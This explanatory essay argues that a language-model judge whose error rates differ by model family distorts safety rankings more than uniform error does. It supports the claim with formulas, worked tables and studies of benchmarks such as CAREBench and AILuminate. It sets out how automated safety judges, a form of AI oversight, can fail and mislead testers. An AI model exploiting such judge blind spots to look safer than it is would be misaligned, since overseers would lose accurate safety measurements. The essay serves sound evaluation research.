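# Why judge error that varies by model family distorts comparisons more than random error

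## Judges, model families and the gap being measured

A language-model judge is a language model, or a smaller trained classifier, that grades other models' answers. Safety testers rely on judges because one test can produce thousands of answers, and human readers are slow and expensive. Judges make mistakes, and validation studies usually summarize them in a single figure for agreement with people. To tell which of two models is safer, testers also need to know whether the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both.

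Most models under test belong to a family, which is a line of related models, usually from one developer, such as Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models. Models in a family tend to share training methods, and so share habits of phrasing, refusing and adding warnings. If a judge's accuracy depends on those habits, its error rates will differ between families, and the measured gap between families will partly reflect that difference.

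### From prompts to a ranking

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a child-safety test, follows the usual steps. It collects answers from seven models to 500 prompts in twelve risk categories, from grooming to emotional dependency on a chatbot. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) score every answer from 1 to 5 for how far it makes the risk to a child more actionable. The three scores are averaged with weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and an answer at 1.7 or above counts as unacceptable. The team chose the weights and the cut-off to match human labels as closely as possible. Each model's failure rate is its share of unacceptable answers, averaged over three runs.

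| Model | Failure rate | Also a judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.3% | no |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.0% | yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.9% | yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 33.1% | no |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 33.6% | no |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% | yes |

Read from top to bottom, this is a safety ranking. The judge with 70% of the weight belongs to the same family as the two models with the lowest rates, which looks suspicious but doesn't prove bias. The Claude models may be safer, and GPT-5.4 came last even though it was also one of the judges. The rates alone aren't enough to tell, because a low rate can come from safe answers or from a judge that misses unsafe ones.

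*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, follows the same steps with a confidential ensemble of models as its judge. It converts the percentage of violating answers into one of five grades, mostly by dividing it by the percentage for a reference system. MLCommons names evaluator error as the largest source of error it had observed, and knows that its ensemble flags too many answers as violating. It argues that the reference system's score carries the same bias, so much of the effect on the grades cancels out. This works only if the ensemble errs at about the same rates on the reference system as on the system under test.

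### True rates, flagged rates and two kinds of error

A human reference label is the human raters' verdict on an answer, which researchers treat as the truth when checking a judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that either the raters agree or a fixed rule settles their disputes. *AILuminate* uses a majority of three raters. These labels are still somewhat uncertain. When a second parent relabelled a small sample for Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, the two parents agreed on 78.0% of the labels, and the judge panel agreed with the parents about as well as the parents agreed with each other.

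The true unsafe rate, θ, is the share of a model's answers that the human reference would call unsafe. The flagged rate, p, is the share that the judge calls unsafe. Published "failure rates" and "unsafe rates" are usually flagged rates. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) define their unsafe rate as the fraction of responses judged unsafe under a given protocol, and they warn that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable. The safety gap is the difference between two models' true unsafe rates, but a test with a judge gives the difference between their flagged rates, which is the measured gap.

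What separates θ from p is a two-by-two table of counts. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep a memory of past interactions, includes an audit of its judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, against a human annotator. These are the counts for 855 answers that the agents gave without any stored memory:

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: unsafe | 79 | 4 | 83 |
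| Human: safe | 35 | 737 | 772 |
| Total | 114 | 741 | 855 |

Treat the 855 answers as the output of one model. Its true unsafe rate is 83/855, or 9.7%, and its flagged rate is 114/855, or 13.3%. The flagged rate is too high because the 35 false alarms outnumber the 4 misses. Three more quantities describe the judge:

- Sensitivity, s, is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags: 79/83, or 95.2%.
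- The false-positive rate, f, is the share of truly safe answers that the judge flags: 35/772, or 4.5%. Many papers report specificity instead, which is 1 − f.
- Youden's J is s − f, about 0.91 in this case. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flags safe and unsafe answers equally often has a J of 0, and its verdicts carry no information.

The same audit covers the answers the agents gave while using their memory. The judge flagged 175 of 177 unsafe answers in that condition, but also 112 of 678 safe ones, so f rose from 4.5% to 16.5%. By the annotator's labels, memory raised the unsafe rate by 11.0 percentage points. The flagged rate rose by 20.2 points, so the judge nearly doubled the apparent effect. The audit compares two conditions of the same agents, not two model families, but the arithmetic is the same for any two groups of answers.

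Pooled accuracy can stay high even when a judge's errors fall mostly on one side of a comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) checked an automatic scorer on answers to six kinds of prompt. The scorer's F1, a common summary of accuracy, was 0.916 overall, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% on one kind of prompt to 33.3% on another. Some of that spread may be chance, since there were only 48 answers per kind and a test did not reject equal rates. The reference labels also came from another language model, but the general point doesn't depend on these figures.

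"Positive" means unsafe throughout, much as a positive medical test means disease. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges against 6,642 human labels, uses the same convention. Several papers on correcting judges instead count the good outcome as positive, such as a correct answer in Lee and colleagues or a completed task in Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026). For those papers, s is the published specificity and f is one minus the published sensitivity. Youden's J is the same under either convention.

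A judge's error rate also depends on which answers are in the denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, which is 26 missed violations divided by all 270 answers checked. The published precision implies that about 195 of those answers were truly unsafe, so the judge missed about 13% of them. Dividing the false positives by the roughly 75 safe answers also raises the false positive rate from the stated 3.7% to about 13%.

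The flagged rate also depends on chance, because the prompts in a test are a sample of all those the testers might have used. A different sample would give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this sampling error as a range, calculated by a procedure that captures the long-run flagged rate, p, in 95% of repeated samples. For a flagged rate of 31.9% on 500 prompts, the interval runs from about 28% to 36%, wide enough to contain the rates of Gemini, Grok and Kimi in the child-safety test. With 50,000 prompts, it would extend less than half a percentage point on either side. The interval does not account for the difference between p and θ.

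### Favouritism, uneven error and shared mistakes

Researchers use "judge bias" and "correlated errors" for several different things, and three of them are easy to confuse.

Same-family preference is the extra favour a judge shows to models from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolate it by holding the candidate family fixed and checking whether its answers get more support from the same-family judge than from other judges. They distinguish it from self-preference, in which a judge favours text it generated, and from quality, since a strong family deserves to win often. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges tended to score their own families higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

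Family-correlated error, the subject of this argument, is broader than same-family preference. It occurs when a judge's error rates depend on the evaluated model's family, whatever family the judge itself comes from. Same-family preference is one possible cause. Another is a style of answer that the judge tends to misread. For example, a Llama judge comparing models from two other developers could mistake one developer's long, caveated compliance for a refusal, yet catch the other's blunter compliance every time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a small illustration of family-correlated error. One widely used classifier, fine-tuned from a Llama model, reached 45% accuracy on a Llama model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% on a Gemma model's. Both figures are low because the study labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which made for a hard sample. Accuracy also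 doesn't show the direction of the errors, so working out which model they favoured would require s and f for each model.

A judge that is harsh on every model is a separate case. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses one term for a grader's overall strictness and a separate interaction term for how its scores depend on which model wrote the answer. Both effects seem to be present in *ASSERT* (2026), a pipeline for auditing AI systems. Its Grok 4.3 judge was strict, reporting near-ceiling rates for all three systems tested. But the pipeline's three judges did not all rank the systems in the same order, and strictness alone should not change the order. With 120 transcripts per system, sampling error may explain part of the disagreement.

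A panel has shared mistakes when several of its judges get the same answers wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in total. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 2.9 independent ones on a safety dataset. Shared mistakes make a panel less useful than its size suggests, but they need not distort a comparison. Ten judges could all miss the same subtle harms equally often in every family, and the models would still be ranked in the same order. Shared mistakes distort the comparison when they fall mostly on one family, because adding judges then doesn't cancel them.

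Showing that an error is a family effect also requires more than one model from each family. If a judge misses more unsafe answers from one Claude model than from one Gemini model, the cause may be shared across Claude models or specific to that release. Models in the same family can differ a lot. For example, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are 36 points apart in the child-safety test. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from each of four families. Judges favoured their family's medical answers about as much as their own, but the family average included the judge's own answers, so the two effects could not be separated. According to the paper, separating them would take more models per family and repeated answers from each.

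Any difference in the judge's error rates on two models can distort the measured gap between them, so for that comparison it hardly matters whether the error is specific to one model or shared across its family. But a shared error will probably also affect the family's next release, and averaging over several models in the family will not remove it.

### The claim in four premises

Epidemiologists, as both Li and Crayton point out, have long distinguished non-differential misclassification, where a diagnostic test errs at the same rates in every group, from differential misclassification, where its error rates differ between groups. Uniform judge error is non-differential because s and f are the same for every evaluated family, while family-correlated error is differential.

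The definition covers error rates, whatever their cause. Li notes that a judge can treat every task identically and still have different error rates for two models, if one of them succeeds on tasks where success is harder to recognise. Similarly, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found that judges' apparent preference for their own family disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of fault. Such a finding means the judges weren't playing favourites, but the ranking can still be wrong, because if one family's typical faults are harder to spot, that family still looks safer than it is.

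The claim that family-correlated error does more damage to comparisons than uniform error then rests on four premises.

1. **Uniform error keeps the order of models.** As long as s is larger than f, the measured gap is on average smaller than the true one but points the same way.
2. **Family-correlated error moves the gap.** It adds a term that can be present even when the two models are equally safe, so the measured gap can grow, shrink or change sign.
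3. **More prompts do not remove it.** A larger test pins down each flagged rate more precisely, and the distance between the flagged rate and the true rate stays where it was.
4. **Real judges show it at sizes that matter.** This one is empirical, and "matter" depends on the gap in question. A shift of five points could reorder Gemini, Grok and Kimi in the child-safety test, which lie within 1.7 points of each other. It would make no difference to the order of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4.

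## Error that is the same for every family

Uniform grader error widens the confidence intervals of a comparison. People often say this is its only effect, which can be exactly right when the judge gives numeric scores, but when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, uniform error also shrinks the measured gap between model families.

### Numeric scores

Suppose a judge rates the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and perfect scoring would give one model an average of 2.0 and another an average of 1.7. If every score instead includes a random error with a mean of zero, the errors cancel over many answers, so the expected gap is still 0.3. But the errors add variance. If the true scores within each model and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the variance doubles and testers need twice as many answers for the same precision.

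A constant offset does even less harm. A judge that scores every answer half a point too high raises the averages to 2.5 and 2.2, but the difference between them stays at 0.3.

Neither result holds if the size of the error depends on the true score. *Information bias*, a handbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, describes many measurements as a straight-line function of the true value plus random error. The intercept of the line is the constant offset. The slope, which the chapter calls scale bias, doesn't cancel in a difference. In one example, men reported their protein intake with a slope of 0.67 on a logarithmic scale, so heavy eaters under-reported by 39% and light eaters by 19%. A judge whose scores had a slope of 0.67 would shrink a true gap of 0.3 to 0.2.

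Any rating scale with a top and a bottom tends to produce some scale bias. On a 1-to-5 scale, a judge can't underrate an answer that deserves a 1 or overrate one that deserves a 5, so errors push low scores up and high scores down, and the averages move closer together. A yes-or-no verdict is the extreme case because the scale has only two points.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

The answers that a judge flags are the unsafe ones it catches, sθ of the total, and the safe ones it flags by mistake, f(1 − θ). The flagged rate is therefore

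p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = (s − f)θ + f = Jθ + f

If s and f are the same for two models, the final f cancels when testers subtract one flagged rate from the other:

flagged gap = J × true gap

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive the same relationship and describe the judge as a linear filter on the true difference. J is never more than 1, so on average the measured gap can't be larger than the true one. If J is above 0, the gap keeps its sign, and two equally safe models have equal flagged rates on average. A ranking of many models also keeps its order, since p always rises with θ. If J is below 0, the order reverses, though a tester who knew this could swap the judge's verdicts.

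For example, a judge with s = 0.90 and f = 0.02 on both model A and model B has J = 0.88.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 8% | 5% |
| Unsafe answers flagged, per 1,000 answers | 72 of 80 | 45 of 50 |
| Safe answers flagged, per 1,000 answers | 18.4 of 920 | 19 of 950 |
| Flagged rate | 9.04% | 6.40% |

The measured gap is 2.64 points instead of 3. Most of the reduction comes from missed unsafe answers, because the judge misses 8 in every thousand answers from A and 5 in every thousand from B. The rest comes from false alarms, which are slightly more common for B because B has more safe answers to misjudge. The less safe model benefits even though the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

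Uniform error in yes-or-no verdicts multiplies the expected gap between models by J and usually makes that gap harder to detect. The models still stay in the right order on average as long as J is above 0.

### What more prompts can do

The standard error of the measured gap is the typical amount by which it varies by chance from one test to the next. Dividing the expected gap by the standard error gives z, and testers usually call a gap statistically significant when z is above 1.96. For models A and B, with the two sets of answers treated as independent samples, the figures are:

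| Prompts per model | Standard error (points) | z | Typical 95% interval for the gap (points) | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.69 | 1.6 | −0.7 to 5.9 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 7.0 | 1.9 to 3.4 | negligible |
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 22 | 2.4 to 2.9 | negligible |

With 500 prompts the test is inconclusive, and about one test in seventeen would show B giving more unsafe answers than A. With 10,000 prompts there is practically no doubt that A is less safe. More data helps identify the safer model, but it doesn't correct the estimate of how much safer that model is. At 100,000 prompts the typical interval has narrowed around 2.64 points and no longer contains the true gap of 3 points.

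With a perfect judge, the comparison would reach a z of 1.9 at 500 prompts. Testers using the imperfect judge need about 52% more prompts to match that. The smaller gap alone would require 29% more, and the extra variance in the flagged rates accounts for the rest.

Judge error increases the number of prompts needed much more when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose the true rates are 0.2% and 0.1%. To reach an expected z of 1.96, testers need about 11,500 prompts per model with a perfect judge and about 207,000 with this one. The difference is so large because f, at 2%, is at least ten times the true rates, so false alarms on safe answers outnumber real detections by more than ten to one.

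Collot and colleagues recommend choosing a judge by J, or equivalently by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2. They simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each for a comparison of five models. When they chose by balanced accuracy, they picked the judge that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% when they chose by ordinary accuracy. They also compared two real judges on 1,000 labelled answers, of which 8.3% were violations. One judge had an accuracy of 0.90 and a J of 0.49, and the other had an accuracy of 0.85 and a J of 0.61. They prefer the less accurate judge because it preserves more of the gap between models.

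However, that judge also flagged 133 safe answers, compared with 69 for the other judge, and these false alarms add noise. The published counts imply that detecting a small gap at a true rate near 8.3% would take almost the same number of prompts with either judge. At a true rate near 1%, it would take about 10% fewer with the judge that has the lower J. J determines how much of the true gap appears in the measured rates, but for rare harms a low false-positive rate can matter more.

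### What uniform error still gets wrong

Flagged rates still misestimate each model's true rate. For the judge in the example, the flagged rate equals the true rate only when θ is 16.7%. Below that point the flagged rate is too high, because false alarms outnumber misses, and above it the flagged rate is too low. This point depends on the judge. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75%.

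This error also affects pass-or-fail thresholds. If a developer releases only models with an unsafe rate below 6%, model B should pass because its true rate is 5%, but it fails because its flagged rate is 6.40%. A larger test would only make the wrong decision look more certain. Testers who know s and f can recover the true rate by inverting the formula.

Uniform error can also distort ratios. A's true unsafe rate is 1.6 times B's, but its flagged rate is only 1.41 times B's, because f adds the same amount, about two points, to both. Uniform misses cancel in a ratio because they multiply both rates by s, but uniform false alarms don't. This weakens the case for relying on the reference system in *AILuminate* to cancel the judge's bias, since that judge's main problem is false alarms.

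The guarantee about order is of little use when J is close to 0. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a J of 0.094 (95% interval −0.056 to 0.247) for Mistral Large grading a Gemma model's answers to biology questions. A judge with that J on both models would shrink a gap of 3 points to less than 0.3. If the variance stayed the same, detecting the smaller gap would take about a hundred times as many prompts. The interval also includes negative values, so the judge might put the models in the wrong order even with unlimited data. Diagnostic tests in epidemiology have the same problem. Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues, in *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology*, warn that low sensitivity and specificity can have a "catastrophic effect" on the power to detect a change in a disease rate.

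### Non-differential misclassification

The shrinkage result goes back at least to 1954, when the statistician Irwin Bross published *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables*. The standard significance test for such a table assumes that every classification is correct, and Bross asked how misclassification affects its conclusions. One of his examples was a large mental health survey, where researchers can't get a psychiatric diagnosis for every respondent and instead sort people by a questionnaire score. Safety testers make a similar substitution when they replace human readers with a judge.

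In *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), Gullen, Bearman and Johnson credit the formula used above to a 1956 paper and apply it to disease rates in two populations, such as New York and Chicago. The apparent difference is the true difference multiplied by J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. They assume that the error rates are the same in both cities and that nobody is counted in the wrong city. Mistakes about the city would shrink the difference further. If the populations are equal and all error rates, including those for city, are 10%, the multiplier falls from 0.8 to 0.64. Safety testers avoid this problem because they know which model wrote each answer.

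Gullen and colleagues found the result partly reassuring because, if each type of error affects fewer than half of the people it could affect, the population with the higher true rate also has the higher apparent rate, and the comparison is conservative. Clinical trials are an even closer parallel to a judge, since researchers often classify each patient as having responded to treatment or not. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that if misclassifications are equally common with and without the treatment, they make the treatment look less effective than it is.

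Many epidemiologists came to rely on this as a rule of thumb, and some concluded that any study with uniform error must have underestimated the effect. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) object in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* that the rule describes the average over many repetitions, while a single study also contains chance error. They simulated studies of 10,000 people in which exposure to a risk factor raised the risk of disease from 1% to 1.5%, and exposure was detected with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The estimate was too high in 19% of the simulated studies and had the wrong direction in 9%. When the baseline risk was 10%, both problems practically disappeared. The distinction between one study and the average also applies to judges, but these percentages don't, because the simulated errors were in the exposure and not the outcome.

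In the example with models A and B, about 42% of tests with 500 prompts would show a gap larger than the true 3 points. A gap must be at least about 3.3 points to be significant with that many prompts, so testers who report only significant gaps will usually exaggerate the difference, even though the judge shrinks it on average.

The rule has other conditions, and Jurek and colleagues list several that studies often break. A common way is to turn a continuous measurement into categories, as the child-safety test does when it applies its cut-off of 1.7 to the panel's scores. Suppose a judge with that cut-off adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every score, whichever model wrote the answer. It will flag 8% of safe answers whose true score is 1.0, but 34% of those whose true score is 1.5. If one family's safe answers mostly have true scores near 1.0 and another's mostly near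 1.5, the judge will wrongly flag more of the second family's safe answers, even though the noise in the scores is the same for both.

The rule also requires the error rates to be exactly equal. Jurek and colleagues warn that even small differences between the rates can make the measured effect substantially larger than the true one.

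## Error that differs between families

Gullen and colleagues could call a comparison conservative because they assumed equal error rates in both populations. If a judge's error rates differ between families, the comparison is no longer guaranteed to be conservative, because the measured gap includes a second term that comes from the difference in error rates.

### The bias formula

Take the judge's error rates on model A, s and f, as the reference. On model B, from another family, let the rates be s + δs and f + δf. A positive δs means that the judge catches a larger share of B's unsafe answers, and a positive δf means that it wrongly flags a larger share of B's safe ones. Either makes B look worse. The two flagged rates are

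pA = JθA + f

pB = (s + δs)θB + (f + δf)(1 − θB) = JθB + f + [θB·δs + (1 − θB)·δf]

where J is s − f, the judge's Youden's J on model A. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

flagged gap = J(θA − θB) − [θB·δs + (1 − θB)·δf]

The first term is the shrunken gap that uniform error would produce. The bracketed term is the family shift, the amount by which the change in error rates raises B's flagged rate. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* likewise uses separate sensitivity and specificity for treated and untreated patients in clinical trials. Using B as the reference instead would divide the flagged gap differently between the two terms but would not change its size.

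Suppose A is the less safe model and J is above 0. The judge then puts the models in the wrong order, on average, when

θB·δs + (1 − θB)·δf > J(θA − θB)

That is, the family shift has to exceed the shrunken gap. A smaller shift is enough when the judge is weak, because a low J makes the right-hand side smaller.

In the running example, A's true unsafe rate is 8% and B's is 5%, and the judge has s = 0.90 and f = 0.02 on both. Now suppose its false-positive rate f is 0.06 on B, perhaps because models in B's family often explain what they are refusing to do and the judge misclassifies some of those explanations as help. In every 1,000 answers from B, the judge still flags 45 of the 50 unsafe ones, but it also flags 57 of the 950 safe ones instead of 19. B's flagged rate is therefore 10.2%, against 9.04% for A, so the safer model looks worse. With equal error rates, A's flagged rate would be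 2.64 points higher than B's, but the extra false positives add 0.95 × 4 = 3.80 points to B's rate, which changes the gap to −1.16 points.

The true gap is 3 points in every row of this table:

| False-positive rate on B | B's flagged rate | Measured gap, A minus B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% | 4.54 |
| 2% (same as on A) | 6.4% | 2.64 |
| 4% | 8.3% | 0.74 |
| 6% | 10.2% | −1.16 |
| 8% | 12.1% | −3.06 |

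The measured order of the two families reverses when the judge's false-alarm rate on B passes about 4.8%. In the first row, where the judge never raises a false alarm on B, the measured gap is 1.5 times the true gap. Uniform error can exaggerate a gap only by chance.

A judge can be highly accurate and still distort a comparison. On equal numbers of answers from A and B, the uniform judge in the second row is right 97.5% of the time. Suppose another judge also catches 90% of unsafe answers from both models, but never flags a safe answer from A and wrongly flags 3.5% of B's safe answers. It is right slightly more often, 97.7% of the time, yet it flags 7.2% of A's answers and 7.8% of B's. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that judge bias can disturb a ranking even when the judge's accuracy is high.

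The same is true of numeric scores. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) say that a metric that treats systems differently is like a measuring stick whose length depends on what it measures. They studied XCOMET, a trained translation metric, on 15 Chinese-to-English systems. They converted its scores to the human rating scale using a single curve for all systems. The differences between each system's average converted score and its average human score ranged from −0.82 to +2.00.

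Human raters put Lan-BridgeMT first, 0.205 points ahead of a system that used GPT-4. The metric underrated both, but it underrated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.326 points more. Because this difference exceeded the gap in human scores, the metric placed the GPT-4 system ahead. The metric was most accurate on a third system, ONLINE-A, with an error of 0.027 points, but ONLINE-A still dropped two places because the metric overrated two close competitors.

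### False alarms when harms are rare

The family shift weights δs by θB and δf by 1 − θB. When 5% of B's answers are unsafe, one extra point of false positive rate moves the gap by 0.95 points and one extra point of sensitivity moves it by 0.05, because B gives 19 safe answers for every unsafe one.

In the running example, only a very large difference in sensitivity would change the order. If the judge caught all of B's unsafe answers, the gap would fall from 2.64 to 2.14 points. To reverse the order through sensitivity alone, the judge would have to catch fewer than 57% of A's unsafe answers while catching 90% of B's.

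Statisticians knew about this problem in medical screening by the 1970s. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference*, examined two-by-two tables with realistic levels of error and attributed most of the bias to the false-positive rates, particularly the difference between them.

*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports a simulation of vaccine studies. With no false positives, a five-point difference in sensitivity between vaccinated and unvaccinated people multiplied the estimated odds ratio by 1.09 in one direction and by 0.96 in the other. With a false-positive rate of 1% in both groups, the first figure rose to as much as 1.38. Some of that distortion comes from the uniform false-positive rate, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of differing error rates, but the imbalance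 between the two kinds of error is the same.

For very rare harms, the tolerance is close to zero. If the true unsafe rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, the same judge shrinks the gap to 0.088 points, so a false-positive rate of 2.1% on the safer model and 2.0% on the other is enough to reverse the order. No validation study with a few hundred human labels could detect a difference that small.

The weights swap when most answers are unsafe. In a test built from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, 80% of B's answers might be unsafe. A point of δs would then move the gap by 0.8 points, and a point of δf would move it by 0.2. Testers therefore need some idea of how common the harm is to judge whether a difference in error rates is harmless. A validation report that gives only the share of unsafe answers caught is adequate for some jailbreak tests but nearly useless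 for rare harms.

### Why more prompts make it worse

Here is the running example with a false-positive rate of 2% on A and 6% on B. The z column shows how many standard errors the expected gap lies on the wrong side of zero.

| Prompts per model | Standard error (points) | z | Typical 95% interval for the gap (points) | Chance that B looks less safe | Chance that B looks significantly less safe |
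|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.86 | 0.6 | −4.8 to 2.5 | 73% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.42 | 2.8 | −2.0 to −0.3 | 99.7% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 8.8 | −1.4 to −0.9 | practically certain | practically certain |

With uniform error, the chance of ranking the models in the wrong order was 6% at 500 prompts and negligible at 10,000. With the extra false alarms on B, the chance is 73% at 500 prompts and rises as prompts are added. Most testers would report an inconclusive result at 500 prompts, but at 10,000 they would usually publish a statistically significant finding that the safer model is the more dangerous one.

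Suppose two models are equally safe, each with a true unsafe rate of 5%. With uniform judge error, a standard significance test reports a difference in 5% of comparisons, as designed. If the judge's false-positive rate is 2% for one model and 6% for the other, the test reports a difference in about 59% of comparisons at 500 prompts per model, and in practically all of them at 10,000.

Epidemiologists call this kind of error systematic. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* describes it as error that would remain even in an infinitely large study, whereas random error shrinks as a study gets larger.

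An ordinary 95% confidence interval accounts only for random error. In the running example, 94% of these intervals at 500 prompts contain the true gap of 3 points when the judge's error is uniform. With the extra false alarms on B, 39% do at 500 prompts and practically none do at 10,000.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the target value less and less often as the number of items grew. Messing attributes this to variance from the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt, which more items don't reduce. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included this variance.

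### What "correlated" means

So far, the family shift has been a fixed number. Calling the errors "correlated" describes the same shift when its value isn't yet known.

Suppose that n errors each have variance σ², and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their mean:

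σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

If ρ is 0, this variance is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the test grows. If ρ is above 0, it never falls below ρσ². Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several people from each household, because members of a household tend to resemble each other and the second interview adds less than the first. They express the loss as an effective sample size, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With ρ = 0.01, 1,000 prompts average out the judge's errors only as well as about 91 independent ones would. Ten thousand prompts raise the effective sample size to 99, and it can never exceed 100.

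To see which correlations matter for a comparison, split the judge's error on each answer into parts:

error = u + v + w

Here u is common to every answer the judge grades, v is common to all answers from one family, and w is specific to the answer. When testers subtract one model's average from another's, u drops out. The family parts leave vA − vB, and the individual parts leave a difference of two averages that shrinks with n. If the parts vary independently, the variance of the error in the gap is

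2σv² + 2σw²/n

where σv² and σw² are the variances of v and w. More prompts reduce only the second term.

A judge that is harsh on every model has a large u. Its errors are strongly correlated, but the shared error cancels when models are compared, apart from the shrinkage in yes-or-no verdicts. A judge that is harsh on one family has a large v for that family, and this error distorts comparisons with other families because it is shared only within the family.

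Even a small correlation between the judge's errors on answers from the same family can distort a comparison. In the running example, the judge's error on a single answer from A is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of about 16 points on the percentage scale. A correlation of 0.01 within families would correspond to family effects with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If two families' effects are independent, they would typically differ by about 2.3 points, nearly as much as the 2.64-point gap the judge is supposed to detect. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to distinguish from zero in a validation set.

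Once testers have chosen one judge and two families, vA − vB is a constant, which statisticians call bias. Before that choice, or when testers ask how the comparison might have come out with another judge, it is a source of variance. In either case, adding prompts does not reduce it.

Messing's analysis of safety grading covers three judges and 141 answers from four models to demonstration prompts from *AILuminate*. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the interaction between judge and item for another 16.7%. The judge term mostly reflects differences in overall strictness, the u part, which largely cancel when one judge grades all the models. The interaction is more worrying for rankings. Messing counts each answer as a separate item, so a judge's leaning towards one model would fall under the interaction. The formula for the variance of the average divides that term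 by the number of items, but a leaning that affects all of one model's answers would not average out.

The correlation formula also applies to several votes on one answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries whose votes all came from one judge model. Predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independent errors were typically off by 0.078 on one dataset and 0.093 on another. When the predictions accounted for the correlation between votes, the typical error fell to 0.008 and 0.004. These correlations are between votes, not between answers, so they aren't evidence of a family effect.

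One reason a judge's errors might differ between families is that the judge shares more mistakes with some families than with others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses each model in turn as the judge and scores the other models against the judge's own answers to benchmark questions, so a model that makes the same mistake as the judge gets credit for it. Judges inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and did so most for models from their own provider or family, which probably share more of their mistakes. Grading a conversation for safety is a different task, but a judge that doesn't recognise some kind of harm might well overlook it most often in answers from models that don't recognise it either.

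### When the bias matters less

In a small enough test, chance distorts the comparison more than the family shift does. With false-positive rates of 2% and 6%, the standard error of the measured gap is larger than the 3.80-point shift until each model gets about 120 prompts. A pilot with 50 prompts would gain more from extra prompts than from a better judge. But the shift still makes wrong rankings more likely. With 100 prompts per model, perfect grading would put A and B in the wrong order in roughly 19% of tests, uniform error in 24%, and the judge with extra false alarms on B in 61%.

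A better argument for tolerating bias is that the alternative may be worse. Human labels are expensive, so testers who insist on them may have only a few, and a small sample of perfect labels can easily favor the wrong system. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) examined how often human ratings and automatic metrics picked the wrong system, an error in the sign of the gap, across 1,324 pairs of machine translation systems. They treated human ratings as unbiased but noisy, and automatic metrics as biased but steady.

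BERTScore, a metric that compares a translation with a reference translation, disagreed with the human ranking on 10.2% of pairs of systems. Wei and Jia estimate that it would still be wrong on 8.6% with unlimited test sentences and noise-free human rankings. Even so, it was as accurate as human raters with 600 judgments per system. For summaries, ROUGE, which counts overlapping words, was wrong on about 29% of pairs, and nearly all of that error was bias. Wei and Jia also found that BERTScore reached statistical significance on more than half of the pairs where the human ratings did not, but a significant result from a biased metric may only be a precise measurement of its bias.

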